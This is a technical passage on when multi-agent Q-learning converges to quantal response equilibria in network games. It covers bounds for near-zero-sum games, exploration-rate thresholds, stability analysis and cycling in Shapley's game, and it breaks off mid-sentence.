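Being close to a zero-sum game doesn't guarantee convergence. Sato and Crutchfield found a limit cycle in a rock-paper-scissors game whose tie payoffs added up to 0.525, so the game was within 0.27 of a zero-sum game. In their chaotic example, the tie payoffs added up to only 0.135, so that game was within 0.07. Both examples had very little exploration, and at low T the region given by the bound is large.

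Candogan and colleagues give an example of fictitious play with two players and three actions. If both players earn 1 when their actions match, play converges to a pure equilibrium from every pure starting point. If they earn 1 − θ for matching instead, play oscillates as in Shapley's game, however small θ is.

The agents must explore above a threshold that depends on the payoffs to guarantee that play converges. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) reports that convergence requires more exploration the further a game is from perfect competition.

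### How much the bound rules out

For three agents with δ = 1 and T = 0.75, the bound on the total KL divergence is 3 × 1/0.75 = 4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If each agent has two actions and plays them 50:50 at the zero-sum QRE, an agent that plays one action with probability x is −½ ln(4x(1 − x)) nats away from the QRE. The bound excludes almost nothing in this example, because all three agents could play one of their actions as rarely as 1.8% of the time at once, or a single agent could go down to 0.01% if the other two stayed at 50:50.

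To keep an agent between 25% and 75%, the total must stay below 0.144 nats, which requires δ to be at most 0.036 at the same N and T. Few departures from zero-sum are that small in a game with payoffs of around 1.

Much of this weakness comes from one generous step in the proof, which charges every agent the full error δ at all times. An agent incurs an error that large only if it has moved all of its probability away from pₖ. If it has moved a share sₖ, the error is at most δsₖ. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, also gives

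KL(pₖ‖xₖ) + KL(xₖ‖pₖ) ≥ 4sₖ²

Let J be the total of these paired divergences over all agents. The errors then add up to at most δ√(NJ)/2, while exploration reduces V at a rate of at least TJ. V falls whenever the second quantity is larger, and since V is never more than J, in the long run

Σₖ KL(pₖ‖xₖ) ≤ Nδ²/(4T²)

This refinement is not in the paper by Hussain and colleagues. It is tighter than their bound whenever δ is below 4T, and the improvement is greatest for small δ, because halving δ divides the bound by four instead of two. In the example with three agents, it gives 1.33 nats instead of 4, and keeping an agent between 25% and 75% now requires only δ ≤ 0.33.

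For a two-player game within 0.005 of zero-sum, with T = 0.1, the original bound confines a 50:50 player to between 29% and 71%, while the refined bound narrows this to between 47.5% and 52.5%. Small measurement errors therefore matter much less than the original bound implies, unless exploration is very low.

### Experiments with perturbed zero-sum games

Hussain and colleagues first tested a chain of three agents with two actions each, all exploring at T = 0.75. They generated a zero-sum game, found its QRE by running Q-learning, and then perturbed the payoffs to make five nearby games. In every perturbed game, play converged to an equilibrium close to the original QRE. The gap grew as they raised the limit on δ from 0.75 to 2.

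A second test on the same chain added fresh noise to the payoffs every 50 steps, with limits on δ of 0.75, 2 and 3. Play never reached a fixed point but stayed around the original QRE, spreading out more as the noise increased. The third test used a network of ten agents and 100 perturbed games, with limits on δ from 2 to 9. After a million steps, the strategies in all 100 games were still grouped around the zero-sum QRE.

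In these tests, play stayed far closer to the QRE than the theorem requires. The bound is 8 nats for the chain with δ = 2 and 120 nats for ten agents with δ = 9. Play stayed closer partly because the games were nearer to zero-sum than the quoted values of δ suggest. The researchers chose the size of the perturbations with a sufficient condition, which limits the change in each of the chain's middle agent's payoff entries to δ/16. That agent has two neighbours, and a gain from deviating compares two payoffs against each of them, so the gain changes by at most four times as much as an entry. The chain's actual distance from zero-sum was therefore at most δ/4, or 0.5 when δ = 2. At a distance of 0.5, the refined bound is 0.33 nats.

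The tests are good evidence that moderate errors in payoffs do little harm at T = 0.75. They provide less evidence about cycling, because the motion in the second test came from the changing noise, and the third test recorded only the final strategies, which cannot show whether play had stopped.

### Finding a nearby zero-sum game

To apply the bound to a given network game, one needs a zero-sum game to compare it with. Hussain and colleagues find one by quadratic programming. By the theorem of Cai and co-authors, they need to search only among games in which the payoffs on each link add to a constant. With A for the given payoff tables and Â for the new ones, the programme is

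minimise Σ (‖Âₖₗ − Aₖₗ‖² + ‖Âₗₖ − Aₗₖ‖²) over all links

subject to Âₖₗ(i, j) + Âₗₖ(j, i) = cₖₗ for every link and every pair of actions, and Σ cₖₗ = 0

The solution can be written down by hand. For fixed constants, the smallest change that removes a surplus from a cell takes half of it from each player's payoff.

This programme finds the zero-sum game with the closest payoffs, which may not be the one with the closest incentives. The difference matters in the paper's last test, on the three-agent conflict network that no weights make zero-sum. Each agent has two actions. Write xₖ for the probability that agent k plays its first action. From the printed payoff tables, the first action's advantage over the second is

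−2.7 − 5.6xₖ₊₁ + 4.8xₖ₋₁

where k + 1 and k − 1 are the next and previous agents around the triangle. The researchers report that the distance to their nearest zero-sum game is at most 7.2. At T = 2.5, the highest exploration rate they tried, the bound is then 8.6 nats.

The softmax rule alone gives a more informative bound than that. The advantage always lies between −8.3 and 2.1, so at T = 2.5 every agent eventually plays its first action between 3.5% and 70% of the time, whatever the others do.

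Solving the programme for the printed tables gives a zero-sum game in which the advantage is −0.55 − 5.2xₖ₊₁ + 5.2xₖ₋₁. Its distance from the conflict network is 2.95. A different zero-sum game, with an advantage of −3.1 − 5.2xₖ₊₁ + 5.2xₖ₋₁, is only 0.4 away. The programme misses it because reaching it requires larger changes to the payoffs, including changes to parts that have no effect on incentives. The choice also affects the centre of the region, as the probabilities of the first action at each game's QRE show:

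| Exploration rate | Conflict network | Programme's zero-sum game (distance 2.95) | Closer zero-sum game (distance 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2.5 | 23.9% | 44.5% | 22.4% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.45% | 25.0% | 0.20% |
| T = 0.35 | 0.04% | 17.2% | 0.01% |

With the closer game and the refined bound, the region at T = 2.5 is only 0.019 nats, so every agent must end up playing its first action between about 15% and 31% of the time.

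Minimising δ directly is therefore better. Candogan and colleagues do this for potential games by choosing the nearby potential game that minimises the largest difference in gains from deviating. The same approach works for zero-sum network games. The zero-sum condition is a set of linear equations, so the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

### Does play in the conflict network fail to converge?

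Hussain and colleagues present the conflict network as a case in which Q-learning does not reach a QRE, with plots at T = 0.35, 0.5 and 2.5. The printed payoff tables do not support this claim. If all three agents play their second action, each earns 10.3 and would earn only 7.6 by switching alone. This is a strict Nash equilibrium and the game's only Nash equilibrium.

A stronger check measures the KL divergence from the conflict network's own QRE instead of the QRE of a zero-sum game. Let uₖ be the difference between xₖ and its value at that QRE. The payoff terms in the identity add up to

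−0.8(u₁u₂ + u₂u₃ + u₃u₁)

which is never more than 0.4(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²). With two actions per agent, exploration subtracts at least 4T(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²). The divergence therefore falls until play reaches the QRE whenever T is above 0.1, and all three exploration rates in the experiment were well above that.

The reported behaviour must have another cause. Mixing up rows and columns would not explain it, because the argument depends only on the coefficients −5.6 and 4.8, which this leaves unchanged. The plots may come from a different game, or the learning steps may have been too large for the equations to apply. At T = 0.35, the three agents converge with small learning steps but can cycle with α = 1, where they respond only to the latest round. If one agent starts on its first action and the others on their second, the agents take turns playing the first action, in order around the triangle,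 indefinitely.

### Why the distance can overstate the problem

The theorem measures a game's distance to games whose unweighted payoffs sum to zero. A weighted zero-sum game can be far from all of these even though learning converges in it.

The three-action family with parameter β has such a case at β ≈ 0.618, where the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game after reweighting the players' payoffs. The players' total payoff ranges from 0.382 to 1 across the cells. By the game's symmetry, the distance to the nearest unweighted zero-sum game is half that gap, or 0.309. The bound for two players is therefore 0.618/T, or about 6.2 nats at T = 0.1, yet play converges exactly to uniform for every positive T.

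A smaller unweighted distance does not mean that learning is more likely to converge. At β = 0.5 the total payoff ranges only from 0.5 to 1, so the distance is 0.25, which is smaller than at β = 0.618. But no weights make the game at 0.5 zero-sum, and Sparrow and colleagues found that fictitious play typically ends in a cycle for β below 0.618.

Hussain and colleagues leave weighted games to future work, but their proof extends to them easily. Suppose we multiply each agent's payoffs by a weight wₖ of at least 1, and let D be the distance from the rescaled game to the nearest zero-sum game. Repeating the proof with each agent's divergence multiplied by wₖ gives a long-run bound of ND/T on the weighted sum of divergences. The unweighted sum is no larger, so the same bound applies to it. The agents' actual exploration rates don't change.

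The weights need not be known in advance, because they can be chosen together with the nearby game. Candogan and colleagues show how to do this when the target is a potential game, and when the target is zero-sum the problem is again a linear programme. At β ≈ 0.618, weights of 1.618 for the first player and 1 for the second give D = 0, so the bound correctly implies exact convergence.

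## Choosing an exploration rate that guarantees convergence, and its cost

The Q-learning dynamics converge in any finite game if the exploration rate T is high enough. In the KL identity, exploration always pulls play towards the QRE with a strength proportional to T, while payoffs can push play away with a bounded strength that does not depend on T. In a zero-sum game the payoff terms cancel, so any positive T is enough. In other games T must exceed a threshold, and published estimates of that threshold for the same game can differ by a factor of ten or more.

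### A condition that covers every game

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that the dynamics converge to a unique QRE in any game with N agents if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > b(N − 1)

The influence bound b is the most that one other agent can change the reward of any single action by switching its own action.

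A short argument shows why a condition of this form works. Let sₖ be the share of its probability that agent k has moved away from its QRE strategy. If agent l has moved a share sₗ, it has changed each of agent k's rewards by at most b·sₗ. Agent k's payoff term is then at most 2b·sₖ times the sum of the other agents' shares. By Pinsker's inequality, exploration lowers agent k's divergence at a rate of at least 4Tsₖ². Since 2sₖsₗ is never more than sₖ² + sₗ², adding up over all agents gives

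payoff terms ≤ 2b(N − 1) Σₖ sₖ²

exploration terms ≥ 4T Σₖ sₖ²

Exploration wins once T is above b(N − 1)/2, which is half of what the published theorem asks for.

In the rock-paper-scissors game with payoffs for ties, Y can raise X's reward for rock from −1 to 1 by switching from paper to scissors, so b = 2 and the published condition is T > 2. At T = 2, no agent can favour one action over another by more than 2.7 to 1, whatever its opponent does, so this guarantee requires nearly random play. The condition becomes more restrictive with each added agent, because the required T grows in proportion to N − 1.

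The same paper proves that any positive T guarantees convergence in a weighted monotone game, where the weighted payoff terms never add up to more than zero. Among network games, this class includes only those equivalent to zero-sum games. On any one link, reversing one agent's small deviation reverses the sign of the payoff term, so the term can stay at or below zero only if it is always zero.

### Conditions that depend on who plays whom

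Most agents in a large system interact with only a few others. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, used this to find convergence conditions under which the required exploration rate need not grow with the number of agents. Their first condition replaces N − 1 with the number of neighbours each agent has. It also gives each agent its own influence bound, so an agent with few neighbours can explore less than a well-connected one.

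Their other two conditions measure how far each link is from zero-sum. Let A and B be the two players' payoff tables on a link, each with the player's own actions in the rows. Turning B on its side, written Bᵀ, lines the two up, so A + Bᵀ is the table of cell totals. Its norm ‖A + Bᵀ‖ is the largest factor by which this table, used as a matrix, can stretch a vector. Write σ for the largest such norm on any link. The dynamics converge to a unique QRE if

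T > ½σ × (the largest number of neighbours any agent has)

If every link carries the same game, the network's spectral radius can replace the largest number of neighbours. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each linked pair of agents and a 0 for every other pair. It lies between the average and the largest number of neighbours. With N agents, it is 2 in a ring, √(N − 1) in a star, and N − 1 in a fully connected network.

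If each pair's payoffs cancel, σ is zero and any positive T suffices. But σ can be positive in a zero-sum network game where one pair's gain offsets another pair's loss, so one should run the zero-sum test first.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In one of the paper's examples, three agents in a ring each respond to the previous agent. The condition requires T above 8.67, but play converged from every starting point tried at T = 2.7. At low T, play followed a limit cycle close to the edges of the strategy space.

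### Working the conditions out for one game

Take the rock-paper-scissors game with tie payoffs of 0.5 for X and −0.3 for Y. Wins and losses cancel in the table of cell totals, which leaves 0.2 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so σ = 0.2. Two linked agents have a spectral radius of 1. The 2024 condition therefore gives T > 0.1. Leonte and colleagues published a version in 2025 without the factor of one half,

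T > ‖A + Bᵀ‖ × (spectral radius)

which gives T > 0.2. They dropped the half because their proof lets either agent on a link take either role, and it bounds the two roles separately.

A direct calculation, which is not in these papers, brings the threshold down to 0.05. Let u be X's strategy minus the uniform one, v the same for Y, and |u|² the sum of the squared entries of u. Only the tie payoffs survive in the sum of the two payoff terms:

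0.2 u·v ≤ 0.1(|u|² + |v|²)

For the exploration terms, suppose X has moved a share s of its probability. The symmetrised KL divergence, KL(p‖x) + KL(x‖p), is at least 4s² by Pinsker's inequality. The positive entries of u add up to s and the negative ones to −s, so |u|² is at most 2s². The symmetrised divergence is therefore at least 2|u|². The same holds for Y, and with V for the total divergence from uniform play,

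dV/dt ≤ (0.1 − 2T)(|u|² + |v|²)

This is negative whenever T > 0.05. The 2024 proof uses only T|u|² as the lower bound on exploration's contribution, because it allows a vector to change in any direction. But probabilities must sum to one, and in the directions that keep that sum fixed, exploration contributes at least 2T|u|².

The calculation extends to any network game, whether or not the links carry the same game. On each link the payoff terms add up to at most σ|uₖ||uₗ|. Adding over the links gives at most half of σ times the spectral radius times Σ|uₖ|², so convergence follows if

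T > ¼σ × (spectral radius)

The next table gives the exploration rate that each condition requires when 101 agents play this rock-paper-scissors game with their neighbours.

| Network | Any game | Largest number of neighbours | Same game on every link | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Star | 200 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fully connected | 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

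The norm also has a weakness, because it counts parts of the payoffs that learners ignore. In the three-action family with parameter β, each row of cell totals contains 1 − β, 1 and β, which add up to 2, so the norm is 2 for every β from 0 to 1. This includes β ≈ 0.618, where the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game and Q-learning converges for every positive T.

The remedy is to subtract the row and column averages from the table of totals and add back the overall average before taking the norm. At β = 0.2, this reduces the norm from 2 to 0.72. The direct calculation then gives T > 0.18, whereas the 2024 condition gives T > 1. Reweighting the players' payoffs can reduce the norm further, to zero at β ≈ 0.618.

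### Networks drawn at random

A designer may know only roughly how densely agents will connect, for example when robots communicate with whichever others are in range. Leonte and colleagues treat the network as random. In their simplest model, each pair of agents is linked with probability p, independently of the others. With probability at least 1 − ε, the spectral radius is then no more than

R = (N − 1)p + √(2(N − 1)p(1 − p)L) + ⅔L, where L = ln(2N/ε)

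The first term is the expected number of neighbours. If that number stays fixed as the network grows, the rest of the bound increases only with the logarithm of N. A second model divides the agents into communities, with different link probabilities within and between them, and gives a similar bound.

The paper's main theorem then states that the dynamics converge with probability at least 1 − ε if T > R. The printed condition cannot be right because it omits the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 100 makes the required T 100 times larger but leaves R unchanged. The lemma behind the theorem includes the missing factor, so the condition should be T > ‖A + Bᵀ‖ × R. The theorem for communities has the same omission. For the rock-paper-scissors game above, the printed threshold is five times the corrected one, which does no harm. In games with a norm above 1, the printed threshold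 is lower than the proof supports.

For 200 agents with p = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, R is about 29, although an agent has only about ten neighbours on average. The corrected condition is then T > 5.8. The actual spectral radius of such a network is typically about 11, for which the direct calculation requires only T > 0.55. Once the network exists, computing its spectral radius is better than relying on R.

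### Where simulated play failed to converge

Leonte and colleagues simulated three games on random networks: the rock-paper-scissors game with tie payoffs 0.5 and −0.3, the three-action family at β = 0.2, and conflict networks with random payoffs. They ran the discrete update with α = 0.1 for 4,000 steps, using expected rewards, and checked whether strategies still varied over the last 300 steps. Most networks had at most 200 agents, and one set of runs used 250. The main runs used link probabilities from 0.05 to 0.25 and exploration rates from 0.05 to 4.25. Further runs, with up to 50 agents, covered link probabilities up to 1.

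Play failed to converge at low T, and in denser networks it also failed at higher T. In the rock-paper-scissors game with p = 0.05, all 50 runs converged at some T below 2, even with more than 150 agents. With p = 0.75, play could fail to converge with as few as 25 agents. In networks of 200 agents with five communities, strategies varied less at the end of the run in the more sparsely linked communities, which suggests that these communities need less exploration.

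The 2024 paper had found the same pattern on fixed networks. As the number of agents grew, the smallest T at which play converged stayed the same in a ring, rose linearly in a fully connected network, and rose more slowly in a star.

These results support the advice to keep networks sparse, but they are weaker evidence about the threshold in the equations. As the paper describes them, the conflict networks give each player a single prize value, which makes them equivalent to zero-sum games. The Q-learning dynamics therefore converge at every positive T. The runs were long enough, since with α = 0.1 the equations shrink the divergence by a factor of at least e⁴⁰⁰ over 4,000 steps. The failures to converge in those games must therefore come from the size of the learning steps.

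Step size probably explains much of the rock-paper-scissors boundary as well. Suppose every link carries ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which is exactly zero-sum. Linearising the discrete update around uniform play shows that, with α = 0.1, the equilibrium is stable only if T is above about 0.13 times the spectral radius. This threshold is about 1.5 for 200 agents at p = 0.05 and about 2.4 for 25 agents at p = 0.75, close to where the simulations failed. When such a failure appears, it makes sense to try a smaller α before raising T.

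### How far a QRE is from Nash equilibrium

Raising T stabilises learning but changes what the agents learn. At a QRE, the reward for action i equals T ln xᵢ plus a constant, so the most an agent could gain by switching to its best action is exactly

T(ln x_max − Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ)

where x_max is its highest probability. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues derive this formula and show that the gain is always below T ln n for an agent with n actions. In the usual terminology, a QRE is a (T ln n)-approximate Nash equilibrium.

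The paper's exact maximum gain is 0.28T for two actions, 0.46T for three and 1.10T for ten, well below the T ln n values of 0.69T, 1.10T and 2.30T. The gain is zero if the QRE is uniform, because all actions then earn the same. This is the case in the rock-paper-scissors game, so a high T does not move the equilibrium away from Nash, and there is no reason to keep T close to the stability threshold.

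Matching pennies with unequal stakes is a more typical example. The matching player earns 9 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, and the opponent earns 1 for a mismatch. At T = 1, the matching player chooses heads 89% of the time and the opponent chooses heads 31% of the time. The matching player could raise its expected payoff by 0.23 by always playing heads, and the opponent could raise its own by 0.25 by always playing tails.

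Yet both earn more than at the Nash equilibrium. The matching player gets 2.59 instead of 0.90, and the opponent gets 0.65 instead of 0.50. A high T makes each agent's play a worse response to the others, but does not always lower the agents' payoffs.

### Lowering exploration during learning

One compromise is to start with a high T and then reduce it, which is called annealing. In zero-sum network games, the learning equations still converge when T is lowered to any positive value, because each positive T has one QRE that attracts all interior play. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) uses the QRE as an intermediate target for reaching an approximate Nash equilibrium.

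The equations describe the discrete algorithm well only while α/T is small, so α has to fall along with T, which slows learning. If α/T stays at 0.1, the bound for zero-sum games guarantees a 63% fall in the divergence every 100 rounds at T = 0.1, but only every 10,000 rounds at T = 0.001.

Outside the zero-sum class, the equilibrium can stop attracting nearby play when the exploration rate T falls below a stability threshold. The agents may then begin to cycle after appearing to converge for a long time. In the rock-paper-scissors game with tie payoffs 0.5 and −0.3, the equilibrium loses stability at a T somewhat below 0.05, the rate at which convergence is guaranteed.

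*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) includes an algorithm that lowers T until this happens:

1. Start with exploration rates that satisfy one of the convergence conditions, and run Q-learning until play settles.
2. Compute how much each agent could gain by deviating, using the exact formula.
3. Lower T by a fixed amount for the agent with the most to gain, and run Q-learning again.
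4. If strategies still vary over the final stretch of the run, stop and keep the last equilibrium that passed. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In tests of this approach on 500 random games, each with 15 agents in a ring and two actions per agent, the potential gains from deviating generally fell over 150,000 iterations. In a separate game with five agents, the algorithm stopped after about 80,000 iterations because play had become unstable.

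The algorithm needs a coordinator who can see every agent's strategy and set its exploration rate, so the agents are no longer fully independent. Convergence is also no longer guaranteed once T falls too low to meet the condition used in step 1. After that, a run that converges shows only that play settles from that particular starting point, and another might lead to a different equilibrium or to a cycle.

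### Results that rule out a universal method

No uncoupled learning rule can avoid the trade-off by converging to a Nash equilibrium in every normal-form game, according to Leonte and colleagues' summary of *Uncoupled dynamics do not lead to Nash equilibrium* (2003) by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. A rule is uncoupled if each player's strategy does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. Independent Q-learning is uncoupled, since each agent uses only its own rewards.

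*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader result, which applies to any game dynamics that meet a minimal set of requirements, regardless of what the players know about one another. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) gives the technical argument, which uses a game whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop.

Because the space of all strategy profiles has no hole and a loop does, a continuous flow cannot carry the whole space onto the loop. There must therefore be another set of profiles, away from the loop, where play can remain. The paper notes that a similar result holds for learning in discrete steps.

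A game with a whole loop of equilibria is unusual. However, according to Leonte and colleagues, Milionis and co-authors also rule out convergence to approximate Nash equilibria for a wide class of dynamics, so allowing a small approximation does not avoid the problem for those dynamics.

This is consistent with the theorems on sufficient exploration, which guarantee convergence to a QRE. The T they require rises with the payoffs, so the QRE may be a poor approximation to Nash equilibrium. For two agents in a three-action game with b = 2, the all-games condition requires T > 2. The formula then gives an upper bound of 0.93 on what an agent could gain by deviating, even when payoffs range only from −1 to 1.

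The impossibility results concern methods that must work in every game, so they don't rule out guarantees for particular classes of games. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) reviews fully independent Q-learning and reports proofs of convergence to Nash equilibrium only for two-player zero-sum games and for two-player partnership games (where the players share the same payoffs) with countably many equilibria.

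It also describes a method that adds synchronised phases in which all agents hold their strategies fixed. Each agent's values can then become accurate before anyone changes strategy, but the agents must agree on when the phases begin.

Another option is to change which equilibrium the agents learn. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, add risk aversion to the quantal response. Their Q-learning algorithm provably converges in games with changing states and arbitrary payoffs, subject to conditions on risk aversion, bounded rationality and how heavily the players discount the future. As with a high T, the agents reach an equilibrium of altered preferences.

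### Whether play that never settles earns less

If stability requires heavy exploration, an operator might prefer to let play fluctuate. The all-games paper by Hussain and colleagues gives a condition under which fluctuations do not reduce total payoff. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed strategy throughout. If the agents' total regret per round goes to zero in a network game and their time-averaged strategies converge to an equilibrium, their average total payoff is at least as high as at that equilibrium.

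The proof compares what each agent earned with what it would have earned by always playing its own time-averaged strategy. In a network game, payoffs are linear in the neighbours' strategies, so the second amount is the agent's payoff when everyone plays their time averages. An agent without regret must have earned at least this amount, and the time averages converge to the equilibrium.

According to the paper, the total could hide one agent's losses. If each agent's regret vanishes, as it does under the replicator dynamics, the same argument applies to each agent separately, and no agent does worse on average than at the equilibrium.

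However, the advantage can be zero. Under the replicator dynamics, an action's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the agent's current payoff. If all probabilities stay above some positive floor, these differences must average to zero over time, and every agent's average payoff then equals its equilibrium payoff. An agent can earn strictly more only if the probabilities of some actions repeatedly come close to zero.

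In the mismatching game, for example, three agents in a ring each choose between two actions. An agent receives a payoff only if its action differs from the previous agent's, and the payoff is 1 for the first action and 2 for the second. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, found that at low T play cycles near the edges of the strategy space. When the agents use pure strategies and don't all choose the same action, their payoffs add up to 3. At the Nash equilibrium, each agent plays the first action a third of the time and the expected total is only 2.

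The all-games paper simulated a game of this kind and a three-player network version of Shapley's game. In both, the total payoff fell as T increased and the cycles gave way to convergence. The researchers also generated 35 random games with five or seven players and five actions per player. In these games, the total payoff fell on average as T increased, though not in every game.

Raising T also makes play more random, which by itself can reduce earnings in a game with some profitable combinations of actions, so these simulations do not show that convergence itself lowers payoffs. The theorem does not establish whether it does either, because Q-learners with a positive T keep playing inferior actions and so can have lasting regret.

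The random games were not chosen to be competitive either. The mismatching game rewards agents for choosing different actions, so cycling lets them take turns. In a strictly zero-sum game, the total payoff cannot change. If costs are convex in the strategies, fluctuating around an equilibrium can produce a higher average cost than staying at it. An operator willing to accept cycles should therefore measure each agent's average payoff at several exploration rates and compare it with the equilibrium payoff at the same T.

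## Finding where the equilibrium loses stability and cycles begin

An exploration rate T that meets one of the sufficient conditions guarantees convergence, but play may also converge at much lower rates. Finding where an equilibrium stops attracting play requires checking whether small deviations from it grow or shrink. In some games this calculation is unnecessary because exploration rules out cycles.

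### How exploration shrinks the space of possible play

An agent with n actions has n − 1 log-odds, uᵢ = ln(xᵢ/x₁), one for each action after the first. In these coordinates the Q-learning dynamics are

duᵢ/dt = (rᵢ − r₁) − Tuᵢ

The rewards depend only on what the other agents do, so an agent's own log-odds enter its equation only through the last term. Now take a small region of starting points and follow all of them at once. The region's volume changes at a relative rate equal to the sum of the derivatives of each duᵢ/dt with respect to its own uᵢ, which is

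−Σₖ Tₖ(nₖ − 1)

Sato and Crutchfield derived this rate for two players, and the argument works for any number of agents and any payoffs. For two agents with three actions each at T = 0.1, the rate is −0.4, so the region loses a third of its volume in each unit of time.

Shrinking volume does not by itself imply convergence, because a region can also shrink onto a closed loop or a chaotic attractor, both of which have zero volume. The rate is still useful as a check on later calculations, because the eigenvalues at every interior rest point must add up to it.

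### Two players with two actions

With two players and two actions each, each player has one log-odds, so the state of play is a point in a plane. The dynamics shrink every area, but the area inside a cycle would stay constant because no trajectory could cross the cycle. Cycles are therefore impossible. Play stays bounded because each log-odds ends up no larger than the biggest possible gap in rewards divided by T, and bounded motion in a plane without cycles must approach a rest point.

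Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, used this argument to show that play converges in every two-by-two game for any positive exploration rates. They believe an earlier study that reported limit cycles in such games mistook slow convergence for cycling.

Their analysis also gives the eigenvalues, which are the rates at which small deviations from an equilibrium grow (if the real part is positive) or die out (if it is negative). An imaginary part means that the deviation rotates as it does so. When both players have the same T, the eigenvalues at a QRE are

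−T ± √(D₁D₂x(1 − x)y(1 − y))

Here D₁ and D₂ are the cross-differences of the two payoff tables, and x and y are the probabilities of the players' first actions. In a competitive game the cross-differences have opposite signs, so the square root is imaginary and play spirals inwards at rate T. In matching pennies with unequal stakes, the eigenvalues at T = 1 are −1 ± 0.64i. The deviation from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of more than 10,000 during one full turn of the spiral, which takes about ten units of time, so the rotation is barely visible.

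If the cross-differences have the same sign, the learning dynamics can have up to three rest points, and the starting point determines which one the players reach. With equal exploration rates, more than one rest point occurs only in games with three Nash equilibria. With unequal rates, Kianercy and Galstyan found three rest points even in some games with a single Nash equilibrium, for example where one player has a dominant action and the other wants to coordinate. These extra rest points disappear when both players explore very little.

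These results depend on the Boltzmann rule. Under ε-greedy choice, an agent plays its best action except in a fixed share of rounds, when it picks at random. Kianercy and Galstyan cite earlier work in which ε-greedy learners in a prisoner's dilemma never settled from some starting points, and attribute this to abrupt switches in the learners' behaviour.

### Calculating the stability threshold

With a third action or a third player, the state has more than two dimensions, and cycles become possible. Write ξₖ for agent k's small deviation from its QRE strategy pₖ. To first order,

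dξₖ/dt = −Tₖξₖ + Cₖ Σₗ Aₖₗξₗ

Aₖₗ is agent k's payoff table against neighbour l, with k's actions in the rows. Cₖ is a matrix with pₖᵢ(1 − pₖᵢ) on the diagonal and −pₖᵢpₖⱼ elsewhere. Cₖ/Tₖ measures how strongly a softmax strategy responds to small changes in rewards. If the game is not a network game, Aₖₗ becomes the derivative of agent k's rewards with respect to agent l's probabilities.

Let M be the matrix made up of the blocks CₖAₖₗ. If all agents share the same T, every eigenvalue of the dynamics is −T plus an eigenvalue of M. The equilibrium therefore attracts nearby play when T is above the largest real part among M's eigenvalues, and loses that property when T is below it. This gives a procedure:

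1. Start at a high T, where the QRE is unique and close to uniform.
2. Lower T in small steps, solving the softmax equations each time from the previous solution.
3. At each step, compute the eigenvalues of M and compare their largest real part with T.
4. The stability threshold is the T at which the two are equal. Check whether the eigenvalue responsible is real or belongs to a complex pair.

When an equilibrium loses stability through a real eigenvalue, equilibria are normally merging or splitting, and play moves to another equilibrium. If a complex pair is responsible, nearby play starts to spiral away from the equilibrium instead of towards it. This is a Hopf bifurcation, and it creates a small cycle with a period of 2π divided by the imaginary part of the pair.

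Whether the new cycle is stable depends on terms beyond the first order. Close to the threshold T*, and with time suitably scaled, the amplitude A of the oscillation follows

dA/dt = (T* − T)A − cA³

If c is positive, a stable cycle exists just below T*, with an amplitude proportional to √(T* − T). Play moves away from the equilibrium and settles into this cycle. If c is negative, an unstable cycle surrounds the equilibrium just above T*, where small disturbances die out but larger ones do not. Below T*, play jumps to a distant attractor, and raising T slightly above T* again may not return it to the equilibrium. Standard software for bifurcation analysis computes c.

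In the mismatching game, three agents in a ring earn 1 or 2 for differing from the previous agent. If everyone plays the first action with probability x, its advantage over the second is 1 − 3x, so the QRE satisfies ln(x/(1 − x)) = (1 − 3x)/T. The largest real part of M's eigenvalues is 1.5x(1 − x), from a complex pair. Setting this equal to T and solving both equations gives T* ≈ 0.356, where x ≈ 0.39. When T is below T*, the agents stop converging to this equilibrium and begin to oscillate.

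### Why Shapley's game cycles

Shapley's game of 1964 is the member of the three-action β family with β = 0, so the first player earns 1 for matching and the second earns 1 for being one step ahead. Suppose that they play actions 1 and 2. The second player wins, so the first switches to 2. Now the first player wins, so the second switches to 3. Continuing in this way gives

(1, 2) → (2, 2) → (2, 3) → (3, 3) → (3, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 2)

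In each of these six cells, exactly one player wins and the loser has a reason to switch actions. The cycle never visits the other three cells, (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2), where both players get nothing. The players compete over who wins, but they also share an interest in avoiding those cells, which they do by taking turns winning. Their total payoff per round is 1 on the cycle, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium.

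In fictitious play, each player responds to the other's whole history, so players take longer and longer to switch actions. In Shapley's game, each run of the same actions eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and the averages never settle. Q-learners forget old rewards at a steady rate, so their cycle has a fixed period.

The two processes are otherwise close relatives. When T is close to zero, each player keeps to a single action until another one's Q-value overtakes it, and the opponent's Q-values meanwhile move in a straight line towards the rewards this choice produces. In a two-player game, expected payoffs in continuous-time fictitious play move in the same way. This makes results on fictitious play a useful guide to Q-learning at very low T. (The replicator dynamics describe a different limit, in which one first rescales time by α/T.)

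### Thresholds for the β family

For every β, uniform play is a QRE at every T, so the equilibrium stays put and only its stability changes. Each row of a payoff table in this family is the previous row shifted by one place. Multiplying by such a table turns and stretches a deviation, which amounts to multiplying it by a complex number. With ω = exp(2πi/3), the numbers for the two players are

a = 1 + βω² and b = −β + ω²

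At uniform play, C multiplies any deviation by 1/3. The eigenvalues of the dynamics are therefore

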